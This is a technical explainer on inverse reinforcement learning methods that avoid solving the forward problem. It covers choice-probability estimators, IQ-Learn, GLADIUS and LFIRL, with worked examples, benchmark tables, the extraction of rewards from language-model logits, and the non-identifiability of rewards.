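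The calculation is this short because leaving ends the problem. A similar shortcut works for the bus engines. A replaced engine is new whatever the old one's mileage was, so if replacement always costs the same, the Q of replacing is the same at every mileage. Differences in V then depend only on the replacement rate. If the manager replaces 2% of engines at one mileage and 10% at a higher one, V is lower at the higher mileage by ln 5, or about 1.6. In the course slides *Estimating Dynamic Models Without Solving Value Functions*, Ransom uses choice probabilities to estimate the bus-engine model in under two minutes. When no action ends the process, *A simulation estimator for dynamic models of discrete choice* (Hotz, Miller and colleagues, 1994) computes the values by simulating future choices.

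Hotz and Miller proved that their estimates converge to the true parameters as the data grow, and applied the method to parents' decisions about contraception in the National Fertility Survey. Their work came 17 years before OptV, but remained little known in machine learning even after OptV was published. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (2012), Klein, Geist and colleagues named only OptV and a 2011 method based on relative entropy as earlier methods that avoid repeatedly solving the control problem.

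### Expected feature totals

With a reward basis, the same idea produces a value-function basis. Averaging V(s) = Q(s, a) − log π(a|s) over the expert's own actions, and writing Q as the reward plus the discounted next value, gives

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) [r(s, a) − log π(a|s) + γ E[V(s′)]], summing over the actions a

Once we have an estimate of π, this equation is linear in V. If the reward is θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …, its solution is

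V(s) = θ₁F₁(s) + θ₂F₂(s) + … + H(s)

Here F₁(s) is the *expected feature total*, the discounted sum of feature f₁ that the expert is expected to collect from state s onwards. H(s) is the discounted sum of −log π, which measures how unpredictable the expert's future choices are. H(s) depends only on the policy and the dynamics, so it has no unknown weight. The value function therefore has the same weights as the reward, and the totals F₁, F₂, … are its basis.

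Computing these totals is *policy evaluation*, which means working out what a fixed policy will earn, with a feature in place of the reward. This requires no optimisation. Each total is the solution of one system of linear equations, and every system has the same matrix. With the 22 road features from Pittsburgh, each destination would need 23 systems, one for each feature and one for H. A computer would solve them once instead of once per candidate reward.

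In the room, the only reward feature is 1 for staying and 0 for leaving. The expert stays with probability 0.8, and each further minute counts for 0.9 as much, so

F = 0.8 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 2.857

A single choice has an entropy of 0.500, and dividing by the same 0.28 gives H = 1.787. The value function is therefore V = 1.787 + 2.857θ. According to the model, the log-odds of staying are

Q(stay) − Q(leave) = θ + 0.9V = 1.608 + 3.571θ

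The expert's log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, so θ is again −0.062, and substituting it back gives V = 1.609.

With many states and features, the log-odds won't all match exactly, so we choose the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. This is logistic regression with an extra known term. It has no inferior local optima, and it doesn't require solving the forward problem.

### A straight line in place of a curve

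The totals describe the expert's current policy, but an agent with a different θ would behave differently and collect different totals. At θ = 1, the formula gives the room a value of 4.6, but an agent with that reward would almost never leave and would have a value of about 10. The true value is a convex curve in θ, and the formula is a straight line that touches it at the expert's own θ. The formula is therefore exact at that θ if the policy estimate is exact and the features can represent the reward.

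When the policy estimate is poor, the linear approximation is made at the wrong point. The *nested pseudo-likelihood* method, which Aguirregabiria and Mira introduced in 2002, addresses this by refitting the weights over several rounds. In each round, it computes the policy implied by the current weights, recalculates the totals under that policy and fits the weights again. Sanghvi and colleagues explain that if the first policy estimate is close enough to the true one, this leads to the same answer as Rust's algorithm, usually in fewer than ten rounds. The method needs a new policy evaluation only once per round, not for each of the many small weight adjustments within it.

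### How much time it saves

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* compared this method with maximum-entropy learning on standard benchmarks. In a navigation task, 50 iterations of the new method took 271 seconds on a 32-by-32 grid and 3,119 seconds on a 128-by-128 grid, compared with 584 and 15,062 seconds for maximum-entropy learning. In "objectworld", a grid on which the colours of scattered objects determine the reward, the new method was four to six times as fast with neural-network rewards. As the discount factor rose, the running time of maximum-entropy learning grew almost exponentially, while that of the new method hardly changed.

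Sanghvi and colleagues measured much larger savings. Their table gives training times in seconds:

| Task | States | Maximum causal entropy | Repeated policy estimates | One policy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 10,000 | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |
| Objectworld, 16 × 16 | 256 | 32 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Objectworld, 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 472 | 30 | 11 |
| Objectworld, 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |

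All the objectworld rows have four colours. The speedup grows with the number of states, from a factor of 13 on the smallest grid to 103 on the largest.

A difference between the two algorithms probably explains much of the gap between these results and the earlier ones. The 2017 algorithm replaces the backward pass of maximum-entropy learning with a matrix multiplication, but it still runs a forward pass at every step to compute the expected feature counts. Sanghvi and colleagues need neither pass because they calculate in advance how often the expert's policy reaches each state from every starting state and action. The table of these frequencies has 84 million entries for 4,096 states and 5 actions, and would need hundreds of billions for the Pittsburgh map. With a fixed reward basis, we can store only the feature totals instead, which for 22 features on that map come to under seven million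 numbers per destination. This doesn't work for a neural-network reward, which has no fixed features to add up in advance.

### Noise in the estimated policy

These savings require more data. In the 2017 paper's experiments on a grid divided into regions, each with its own reward, both maximum-entropy learning and the new method did badly with fewer than 20 trajectories. With somewhat more, maximum-entropy learning approached the expert's performance while the new method lagged, and beyond 60 they did equally well. In objectworld, maximum-entropy learning matched the expert with about 20 trajectories and the new method with about 40.

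In the example with one room, both methods choose the θ that reproduces the observed frequency, so they are equally sensitive to noise. If there were a thousand separate rooms with the same θ and five recorded choices in each, Rust's algorithm would fit a single θ to all 5,000 choices, and its estimate would typically be within about 0.01 of the true −0.062.

We could instead estimate a separate policy for each room from its five choices. In about a third of the rooms, the expert will have stayed all five times, so the estimated policy is to stay forever. This gives a feature total of 10 instead of 2.857 and an entropy term of 0 instead of 1.787. Fitting one θ with these distorted totals gives about 0.22, so the expert appears to like staying. More choices per room would correct this, but more rooms would not. Pooling the rooms before estimating the policy would also correct it, but we would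 have to know that the rooms are alike.

Repetition helps here too. A second round, using the policies implied by the first, gives a θ of about zero, and a third gives roughly −0.06. But repetition may not help in larger problems. Sanghvi and colleagues tested a grid with obstacles and only three features (path, obstacle and goal), so a few trajectories were enough to estimate the average feature counts. Maximum causal entropy learning did well with little data because it uses only those counts from the recorded behaviour. The methods based on policy estimates did poorly, with or without repetition, until they had more trajectories.

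The advantage disappeared when the features did not help the forward-solving method pool data across states. In the mountain-car task, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, each of the 10,000 states had its own feature. All the methods did badly with few trajectories and became equally good at around 400. In objectworld with neural-network rewards, Sanghvi and colleagues found no difference in quality at any amount of data. Policy estimates are therefore the better choice when data are plentiful or the features are uninformative, while solving the forward problem is better with little data and a few informative features.

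### Learning a reward by classification

A classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state can imitate the expert, but it doesn't provide a reward. Many classifiers score each action with a weighted sum of features and choose the action with the highest score. SCIRL, an algorithm by Klein and colleagues, uses the expected feature totals as the classifier's features, with a separate total for each state and first action. The score is then a Q-function, and the learned weights are the reward weights.

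This version has no entropy term because Klein and colleagues assume that the expert always takes the best action. They prove that if the totals and the classifier are both perfect, the expert's policy is the only optimal one for the learned reward. Otherwise, their bound on how far the expert falls short of optimal grows with the errors in both. With a discount factor of 0.9, misclassifying 1% of the expert's states can add 1.8 times the largest one-step reward to the bound, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient measures how much other policies could shift the car, for example, into states the expert rarely visits. If another policy can reach a state the expert never visits, the coefficient is infinite and the bound is useless.

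The totals are also hard to estimate for actions the expert didn't take. If a driver always turns right at a junction, adding up the features along the recorded drive gives the total for turning right, but not for turning left. When there is no simulator, Klein and colleagues assume that any other action delays the expert's action by one step, so every other action's total is γ times the total for the expert's action.

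They tested this version on a simulated three-lane highway, with 729 features and between 9 and 400 recorded transitions. After about a hundred transitions, SCIRL matched Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which had an exact model of the traffic and solved the forward problem repeatedly. Both came close to the expert. An ordinary classifier with 400 transitions did worse than SCIRL with about ten. One run of SCIRL took about a hundredth as long as the 70 iterations of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

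The assumption about delay removes the comparison between actions. All the alternatives in a state get the same score, so training can only favour weights that make the expert's own totals large. If every available road had potholes, the classifier would give potholes a positive weight. The assumption worked on the highway because the expert could avoid collisions and off-road driving, and did, so the recorded driving contains very little of either.

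A year later, Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013) dropped the feature totals in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*. The first step trains a classifier with any suitable features. The second step treats the classifier's score as a Q-function, subtracts the discounted score of the next state to get a reward for each recorded transition, and fits a reward function to these rewards by regression. The method returns to a value-function basis because the classifier's features have to represent Q directly. They again prove that the expert is nearly optimal for the resulting reward when the errors in both steps are small.

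### Putting the prior on values

Bayesian methods combine the record with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible answers before seeing any data. The prior is usually over rewards, so evaluating each candidate reward requires solving the forward problem. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, compare two ways to avoid this.

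The first model keeps the prior on rewards and has separate features for the reward and the Q-function. A least-squares calculation on the recorded transitions produces a fixed matrix C that converts reward weights into value weights, so finding the value weights for a candidate reward takes only a multiplication by C. The second model puts the prior directly on the value weights and drops C. With the flat priors used in the experiments, fitting either model is a concave maximisation, and the second model is a softmax classifier with value features.

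Neither model includes the entropy term. In the room example, omitting it changes the value to 2.857θ, so matching the expert's log-odds requires θ = 0.39 instead of −0.062. Both estimates fit the same 80%, so we can't determine from the frequencies whether the person likes the room and sometimes leaves by mistake (θ = 0.39) or slightly dislikes it but benefits from being able to choose again (θ = −0.062).

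Tossou and Dimitrakakis compared both models, which had no access to the dynamics, with methods that did. In blackjack, the reward-prior model did better than every competitor, and both models needed much less computing time. On a 32-by-32 grid, the value-prior model did slightly better than the others when data were scarce. In tic-tac-toe, the demonstrator always played a move that was safe against a perfect opponent. Both learned policies scored higher than the demonstrator against a random opponent and never lost to an optimal one. These tests scored the policies in the same environment or game, so they are evidence that value features are good enough for imitation, but not that the method recovers the right reward.

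Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, put a Gaussian-process prior on r(s) + γV(s), the reward of a state plus its discounted value. They also tried representing this function with a neural network. Averaging it over the possible next states gives Q directly, and subtracting γV gives the reward. They developed the method to measure how spinal stimulation changes the movement preferences of patients with spinal cord injuries. In simulation, the accuracy of the learned reward did not rise steadily with more trajectories, which they attribute to large networks overfitting the recorded trajectories.

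### Rare actions and unvisited states

The formula V = Q(leave) − ln π(leave) works well when the expert leaves 20% of the time. If the true rate is 1%, a record of 100 choices has a 37% chance of containing no departures, which makes the estimated value infinite. One departure gives an estimate of 4.6, and two give 3.9. The formula with feature totals is less sensitive to rare actions because it multiplies each log-probability by the probability, and the product goes to zero for an action that never occurs. It can still be badly wrong, as in the example with a thousand rooms.

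Methods that estimate values from recorded transitions have a related problem. The totals depend on the dynamics, and Kang points out that estimating the dynamics takes a lot of data when there are many state variables, and that the errors accumulate over the whole planning horizon. In 2019, Adusumilli and Eckardt proposed avoiding this by updating the value estimate from pairs of consecutive recorded states. Their method uses only the moments when the expert took a reference action with a known reward, so it can't use most of the record if that action is rare.

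These updates can also diverge, as Kang shows with two states. The first always leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, every reward is zero, and the discount factor is 0.99. Let the single value feature be 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, with weight w. The correct w is zero, but an update in the first state moves its value, w, towards the discounted value of the second, 1.98w. An update in the second state pulls w down only slightly, so w grows without limit if 99% of the data come from the first state. Adusumilli and Eckardt's other method solves a full regression at each step, which keeps the target fixed during each regression, but Kang shows that it too can fail to converge on data like these.

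*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces the dependence on one rare action. Its procedure, GenPQR, trains a classifier to estimate the policy, then treats log π as a reward and evaluates a chosen reference policy under it by regression. In the room, with "always leave" as the reference, the value of leaving is ln 0.2 = −1.609 and the value of staying is ln 0.8 + 0.9 × (−1.609) = −1.672. The difference, −0.062, is the reward for staying, obtained without reward features. The regression can use transitions from all the actions, and the reference can be an average over several of them. In experiments, GenPQR was more stable than an earlier neural method when reference actions were rare or there were many actions. The error bounds have separate terms for the policy estimate and the Q-function, but the theory still requires every action to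 have a positive probability in almost every state.

States that the expert never visits are harder to handle. Suppose a commuter always takes the bridge. To infer the commuter's reward from this choice, we need the value of taking the tunnel, which depends on what the commuter would do on the far side. The record contains no choices there, so a policy estimate can only extrapolate from other streets. Rust's algorithm doesn't need those choices, because it computes the best continuation from the candidate reward, and the map gives the reward features of the streets beyond the tunnel.

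## Learning the action-value function with neural networks

GenPQR and the classification methods estimate the expert's policy first and then calculate values from it. A single neural network for the Q-function can replace both steps, because the softmax of its output gives the policy and the rearranged Bellman equation gives the reward. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into an algorithm that later papers often use as a baseline.

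Most neural methods before IQ-Learn, including generative adversarial imitation learning, trained two networks against each other. The first learned to score the expert's behaviour above the second's, and the second learned to behave in ways that raised its score. This training is often unstable, and small changes to its settings can make it fail.

### Searching over Q alone

IQ-Learn starts from the same contest between expert and learner. For a candidate reward, it compares the expert's total reward with the best total that any policy could earn, counting the maximum-entropy model's bonus for randomness. Finding the best total would normally mean solving the forward problem. Garg and colleagues instead choose a candidate Q and calculate the reward that goes with it:

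r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

Q is already the solution to the forward problem for this reward, so the best total from a starting state s₀ is V(s₀). Nakano's estimator for diffusions uses the same shortcut.

The algorithm then looks for the Q that maximises

J(Q) = E[r_Q(s, a)] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] − (1/4α) E[r_Q(s, a)²]

The first and last averages are over the expert's states and actions, with less weight on later steps. The middle average is over starting states, and the factor 1 − γ converts a total into an average per step. The last term penalizes large rewards, more strongly when α is smaller. J is concave when each state-action pair has its own Q-value, but generally not in the weights of a neural network.

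Along one recorded path, each step contributes Q(s, a) − γV(s′) to the first term of J. With the usual discounting, these contributions add up to V(s₀) plus the discounted sum of Q(s, a) − V(s). The middle term of J removes V(s₀), and Q(s, a) − V(s) is the logarithm of the probability of the recorded action. As Kang points out, IQ-Learn without its penalty therefore maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions, as an ordinary classifier does.

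### What the penalty decides

Only the penalty determines the overall level of Q in each state, because adding the same number to every Q-value in a state leaves the choice probabilities, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged.

In the room example, where the expert stays 80% of the time and γ is 0.9, let V be the unknown value of being in the room. The implied rewards are 0.1V − 0.223 for staying and V − 1.609 for leaving, and every choice of V explains the behaviour equally well. A very light penalty selects V = 1.63 because it minimises the average squared reward. The rewards are then −0.060 for staying and 0.024 for leaving.

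This is close to the earlier estimate of −0.062 for staying, which assumed that leaving had a reward of zero. If leaving actually had a reward of −1, the same behaviour would imply a reward of −0.162 for staying, but IQ-Learn would still return −0.060 and 0.024. A stronger penalty would also distort the policy, because it pushes both rewards towards zero, and an agent with zero rewards stays slightly too often.

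Garg and colleagues also consider penalties that limit the range of the reward or make it smooth. Each penalty corresponds to a different measure of the distance between the expert's behaviour and the learner's. In complex environments, training was easiest with the squared penalty, which corresponds to the χ² divergence.

### An implicit reward

IQ-Learn's network represents the Q-function rather than the reward. To calculate the reward for a transition, a user also needs a recorded next state, a simulator or a model of the dynamics. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards depend on the dynamics, which makes them harder to use elsewhere, and suggest training a separate reward model on the finished Q-function.

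In 2021, IQ-Learn achieved between 93% and 100% of the expert's return on five simulated robots, using one demonstration for each and access to the simulator. On the humanoid, the hardest of the five, its return was 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for generative adversarial imitation learning. For a one-legged hopping robot, the recovered reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one.

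Later tests of the reward were much less favourable. Zhang and colleagues say that the implicit reward is inaccurate because nothing strictly forces it to satisfy the Bellman equation. Kang's analysis suggests a more precise explanation. The learned Q always satisfies the Bellman equation for its own r_Q, but the algorithm has no information about the level of Q in each state, so r_Q may differ from the true reward.

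### Why a squared error needs two samples

If we know the reward of one action in every state, a normalisation that economists commonly use, the Bellman equation for that action determines the missing level. We could train Q to fit the recorded choices and, at the same time, minimise the squared Bellman error for the known action:

(r + γ E[V(s′)] − Q(s, a))²

The difficulty is the average inside the square. A log of driving contains one next state for each decision, not the whole distribution of states that might have followed. Using the single recorded state gives the right error on average, but squaring it adds a variance:

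E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²] = (r + γ E[V(s′)] − Q(s, a))² + γ² Var(V(s′))

Suppose the known reward is zero and the action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2. With γ = 0.9, the correct Q is 0.9, so the sampled errors are −0.9 and 0.9. Their average is zero, as it should be, but their average square is 0.81.

The 0.81 does harm because it depends on the values of the next states, which the same network supplies. Training can therefore reduce the loss by moving those values closer together. Changing them to 0.5 and 1.5 reduces the average square to 0.20, even though Q(s, a) was already correct. The likelihood doesn't prevent this, because shifting all the Q-values in a state by the same amount doesn't affect its choice probabilities. The bias therefore distorts the levels that the Bellman term was supposed to determine.

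This is the *double-sampling problem*, and more data does not remove it. Drawing two independent next states for the same state and action would, because one could then multiply their two errors instead of squaring a single error, but a log of continuous states almost never contains such a pair. IQ-Learn's penalty has the same problem when it uses single samples, since it also squares an expression that contains an average.

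### Subtracting the variance

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, remove the extra term with a second network. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, trains this network, ζ(s, a), to predict V(s′) from the current state and action. The best prediction is the average E[V(s′)], and its mean squared error is the variance that the Bellman term needs to lose. The loss for one recorded transition is

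−log π(a|s) + [(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s, a))²]

where the part in square brackets applies only when the expert took the action with the known reward. In the example, ζ is 1, its mean squared error is 1, and subtracting 0.81 × 1 from 0.81 leaves the correct Bellman error of zero.

GLADIUS alternates between the networks, taking one gradient step to improve ζ's predictions and one to reduce the loss for Q. It never solves a forward problem or estimates the probabilities of the next states. After training, it computes the reward as Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a). Because ζ is trained on all the recorded actions, the formula applies to all of them, not only the one with the known reward.

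The loss isn't convex, but Kang and colleagues prove that training still reaches the best solution under certain conditions. The main one is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least proportional to the gap between the current loss and its minimum, so training can't stall while the loss is above its minimum. The proof also assumes that the network can represent the true Q-function. The error in Q from limited data shrinks as 1/√N with N transitions. The error from stopping after T steps shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it can take 16 times as many steps.

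### The bus-engine tests

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on simulated records of Rust's bus-engine problem. Maintenance costs 1 for each unit of mileage, from 1 to 20, and replacing the engine costs 5. Each record follows one bus for 100 periods. They compared GLADIUS with Rust's algorithm, which received the exact dynamics and the correct form of the reward, and with SAmQ, which groups similar states before running value iteration. They also calculated rewards from IQ-Learn and from behavioural cloning, which trains a classifier to imitate the expert. The table gives the average percentage error in the reward:

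| Buses | Rust's algorithm | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 114 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | out of memory | 119 | 46 |

Surprisingly, GLADIUS beats a method with much more information, mostly because its larger errors are at mileages that are rare in the data. Expert managers replace engines early, so the data contain few high mileages, and the average error gives most weight to low ones. In the detailed results for 1,000 buses, 71% of the maintenance decisions were at mileage 1, where GLADIUS was accurate to three decimal places and Rust's algorithm was off by 1.2%. At mileage 10, which never occurred in those decisions, Rust's algorithm was also off by 1.2%, while GLADIUS was off by 6.4%. Rust's estimate would therefore be better for predicting the effect of running engines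 for longer.

IQ-Learn's error stays above 110% however much data it gets. We should expect this, because the method never receives the known reward and a penalty sets the level instead. The comparison shows how much knowing that reward helps, but it gives little evidence about which algorithm learns better from the same information.

Kang and colleagues then added irrelevant variables to the state, each with about 20 possible values, without labelling them as irrelevant. With 1,000 buses, the error of GLADIUS was 1.2% with two extra variables and 11.4% with 100. Rust's algorithm can't handle even ten, which produce about 10¹³ states. These tests show that GLADIUS can ignore irrelevant variables in a huge state space, but the underlying problem still depends on mileage alone. A reward that depended on all 100 variables would be much harder to learn.

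The larger tests also fall outside the convergence theorem, so the network's success in them is an experimental finding. The theorem requires at least as many network weights as there are distinct state-action pairs in the training data. With 100 extra variables, nearly all of the 80,000 training decisions involve a different state, and a network with two hidden layers of ten units has far fewer than 80,000 weights.

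Kang and colleagues expected behavioural cloning to be better than GLADIUS at plain imitation, because it fits the expert's choices without the added Bellman term. They report that cloning consistently did better, but their results are more mixed. In a lunar-landing task with one demonstration, GLADIUS scored 107% of the expert's return and cloning scored 103%. With seven demonstrations, GLADIUS scored 101% and cloning scored 106%. Scores varied by around 10 percentage points or more between episodes, so these differences are too small to show which method is better.

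### Getting Q from a diffusion policy

IQ-Learn and GLADIUS compute V by summing over all available actions. When actions are continuous, as with a robot's joint torques, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no closed form. In that case, IQ-Learn trains a separate policy network and alternates between improving the policy and improving Q. This brings back some of the repeated policy optimization that the method otherwise avoids.

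*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this alternation. Its method, LFIRL, starts with a *diffusion policy*, a network that learns to imitate the expert by removing noise. During training, LFIRL adds random noise to the expert's actions, and the network learns to predict that noise. To choose an action, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in steps.

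The predicted noise also gives the *score* of the action distribution, ∇ₐ log π(a|s), which is the direction in which a small change to the action raises its probability fastest. In the maximum-entropy model, log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since V doesn't depend on the action,

∇ₐ log π(a|s) = ∇ₐ Q(s, a)

The diffusion policy therefore contains the slope of Q with respect to the action, even though nobody has specified a reward.

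If the driver's gaps to the car in front follow a bell curve with a mean of 7 metres and a variance of 4, the score at a gap of 9 metres is −(9 − 7)/4 = −0.5, so a slightly shorter gap is more likely. Integrating the score over the gap a gives Q = −(a − 7)²/8 + b(s). The data determine the curve's shape but not b(s), which could be any number in each state.

LFIRL trains a Q-network to match these slopes. It also requires each recorded action to have a Q at least a fixed margin higher than slightly altered versions of that action. This requirement can conflict with the slopes when the expert acts partly at random. For a recorded gap of 9 metres, the slope implies that 8.5 metres has a higher Q, but the margin requires 9 metres to have the higher Q. In the small maze, a robot trained on the recovered reward succeeded 98% of the time with the default margin, but only 57% with half that margin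 and 61% with double.

### From values to an explicit reward

To find V without computing the integral, Chen and colleagues average over actions from a fixed *reference policy*, such as one that picks actions uniformly at random. The soft value is the number v for which exp(Q − v) averages exactly 1 over those actions. If the reference policy chooses equally between two actions with Q-values of 0 and 2, then v is about 1.43, since exp(−1.43) and exp(0.57) average about 1. A network can learn v in every state by minimising the average of exp(z) − z − 1, where z = Q − v. This loss is convex in v and needs only sampled actions, but if the action space has many dimensions, few random actions may be close to the good ones.

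LFIRL then estimates the unknown offset b(s). A new network chooses b to keep the implied reward small:

minimise the average of [Q(s, a) + b(s) − γ(V(s′) + b(s′))]², plus a small penalty on b(s)²

No reward can follow the end of an episode, so the loss also pushes Q + b towards zero in end states. Apart from these states, the offset comes from the same preference for small rewards as in IQ-Learn, and the expert's choices provide no evidence for it. The squared term uses a single sampled next state, so the double-sampling bias would reappear in a task with random dynamics.

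After adding the offset to Q and refitting V, LFIRL trains a reward network to predict Q(s, a) − γV(s′). A single next state is enough for each target because the targets no longer change during training, so their variance doesn't affect which prediction is best. The trained network gives an explicit reward that a user can evaluate without knowing the next state.

Each network trains once and then stays fixed, so errors pass from one stage to the next. Noisier training actions, for example, make the slopes less accurate, and increasing the noise eightfold reduced success in the small maze from 98% to 68%. LFIRL needs recorded trajectories from the reference policy as well as the expert's demonstrations.

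### Faster training and better correlations

Chen and colleagues compared LFIRL with eight other methods on three mazes, a robot in a kitchen, pushing a T-shaped block, and turning a pen in a robotic hand. The times below are in hours and include training the diffusion policy. The correlations are between the learned and true rewards on the same states and actions:

| Task | LFIRL, hours | Fastest other method, hours | IQ-Learn, hours | LFIRL, correlation | IQ-Learn, correlation |
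|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 | 6.88 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 | 10.10 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 | 10.88 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 | 13.72 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Block | 0.62 | 1.57 | 8.55 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Pen | 1.71 | 3.79 | 14.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

LFIRL had the highest average correlation, at 0.77. The next best was a single-loop method at 0.69, and IQ-Learn averaged 0.53. In the speed comparison, every method had the same number of training steps, so the results don't show how long each would take to reach a given quality. LFIRL also produces only a reward, so a user who wants a working robot still has to solve the forward problem once.

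A high correlation didn't always lead to good behaviour. In the large maze the correlation was 0.84, but a robot trained on the recovered reward reached the goal only 31% of the time, compared with 39% in the medium maze. A correlation over thousands of samples can hide small errors in a few places, and these can matter a great deal when an optimiser exploits them.

When Chen and colleagues removed the offset, performance fell on all the tasks. In theory, a perfect solver would not need the correction, because a wrong offset changes the reward only by potential-based shaping, a change built from a function of the state that leaves the best policy unchanged. The drop probably comes from practical limits: LFIRL clips extreme rewards, an uncorrected offset can act as a false bonus at the end of an episode, and a distorted reward can be harder to optimise.

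The choice of reference policy also affects the return. For the hopping robot, a bell-shaped reference gave a return of 3,868 and a uniform one gave 3,414. For a swimming robot, the uniform reference did better, with a return of 285 compared with 208 for the bell-shaped one. Chen and colleagues note that demonstrations alone can't separate an unknown reference policy from the reward.

### Rewards from a language model's scores

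A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The maximum-entropy model applies the same formula to Q-values. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, we can treat the logits as a soft Q-function and calculate a reward from them.

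Text is a convenient case because its dynamics are known and deterministic. Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the average over next states becomes a single value:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

with no discounting. One more run of the model on the longer text gives V(s′). Nobody has to learn the dynamics, and V(s′) has no variance, so the double-sampling problem disappears. GLADIUS doesn't need its second network for the Bellman error in such cases.

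Texts also form a tree, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues use this to prove a one-to-one correspondence between reward functions and optimal Q-functions. The proof works backwards from the final token of each text. Nothing follows that token, so its Q-value is its reward, and subtraction then gives the reward of each earlier token.

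According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Li and colleagues go further in *Generalist Reward Models* (2025) by proving that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model, whose output they call the *endogenous reward*. *LC-ERD* (2026) similarly proves that next-token training and offline inverse reinforcement learning have the same best solutions, so the logits are a soft Q-function. This fits Kang's analysis, in which IQ-Learn without its penalty maximises the likelihood of the recorded actions, exactly as next-token training does.

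The theorem of Li and colleagues assumes that the training text comes from nearly optimal writers. This is a strong assumption for a model trained on text from many sources, because its logits reflect what people tend to write, including their mistakes.

The rewards also depend on the overall level of the logits, which next-token training doesn't determine. Suppose a token has a logit of 2, and the only two possible tokens after it both have logits of 1. Then V(s′) is 1.69 and the first token's reward is 2 − 1.69 = 0.31. If both later tokens had logits of 6 instead, the model would predict the same probabilities, but the first token's reward would be −4.69. The theorem of Rafailov and colleagues doesn't resolve this problem, because it connects rewards to Q-functions, and the training data determine only the differences between Q-values in each state.

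The total reward of a complete text avoids this ambiguity. Adding up the rewards cancels every intermediate V, which leaves the log-probability of the text plus the value of the prompt. For a given prompt, the endogenous reward therefore ranks complete answers by their probability under the language model.

This makes the reward risky as a training target. Solving the maximum-entropy forward problem for it gives back the original language model, and if we drop the bonus for randomness, the best policy writes the single most probable text. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this preference for safe, predictable wording a *triviality bias*. To correct it, the paper proposes combining the probabilities from a general language model with those from a specialist trained on good examples of the task, and adjusting the reward according to each token's probability.

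*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies language models whose token probabilities serve as their reward. Training such a model on one answer also changes the rewards of other answers, by an amount that depends partly on a token-by-token comparison of the two texts. This is a concern for paraphrases, which can have few tokens in common.

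## What behaviour leaves undetermined about the reward

In IQ-Learn, LFIRL and the rewards computed from a language model's logits, the data don't determine the overall level of Q in each state. A better algorithm or a longer record of behaviour can't determine that level either, because many different rewards produce exactly the same behaviour.

### One free number for each state

Take any reward r with soft values Q and V, and let c be any bounded function that assigns a number to each state. Define a new reward

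r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s′)]

and try Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c(s) as its soft Q-function. Adding c(s) to every Q-value in a state adds c(s) to their log-sum-exp, so Ṽ(s) = V(s) + c(s). The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation is then

r̃(s, a) + γ E[Ṽ(s′)] = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] + c(s) = Q̃(s, a)

Q̃ therefore solves the equation for r̃, which has only one bounded solution. The policy is unchanged, because exp(Q̃ − Ṽ) = exp(Q − V). Changing the reward in this way is called potential-based shaping. The new reward adds c(s) when a driver leaves street s, but it has already subtracted the same amount, suitably discounted, when the driver entered. Only the bonus for the starting street remains, and the driver's choices don't affect it.

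Choosing c = −V turns the reward into Q − V, which is log π. The value function is then zero everywhere, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one and the log-sum-exp of log π is therefore log 1 = 0. An agent with this reward has no reason to plan, since every state is worth the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that any policy that gives every action a positive probability has a maximum-entropy explanation of this kind. This includes a policy that chooses actions at random, so a good fit is no more evidence of a goal here than it was for Nakano's potentials.

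Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the whole set of rewards that fit. For any policy π with positive probabilities and any function v of the state, exactly one reward has π as its maximum-entropy policy and v as its value function:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

The formula follows from substituting the Bellman equation into log π = Q − v. The policy and the value function together determine the reward, but the policy alone provides no information about the value function. With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward has 100 numbers. The policy provides only 80 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must sum to one. The other 20 are the values of the states.

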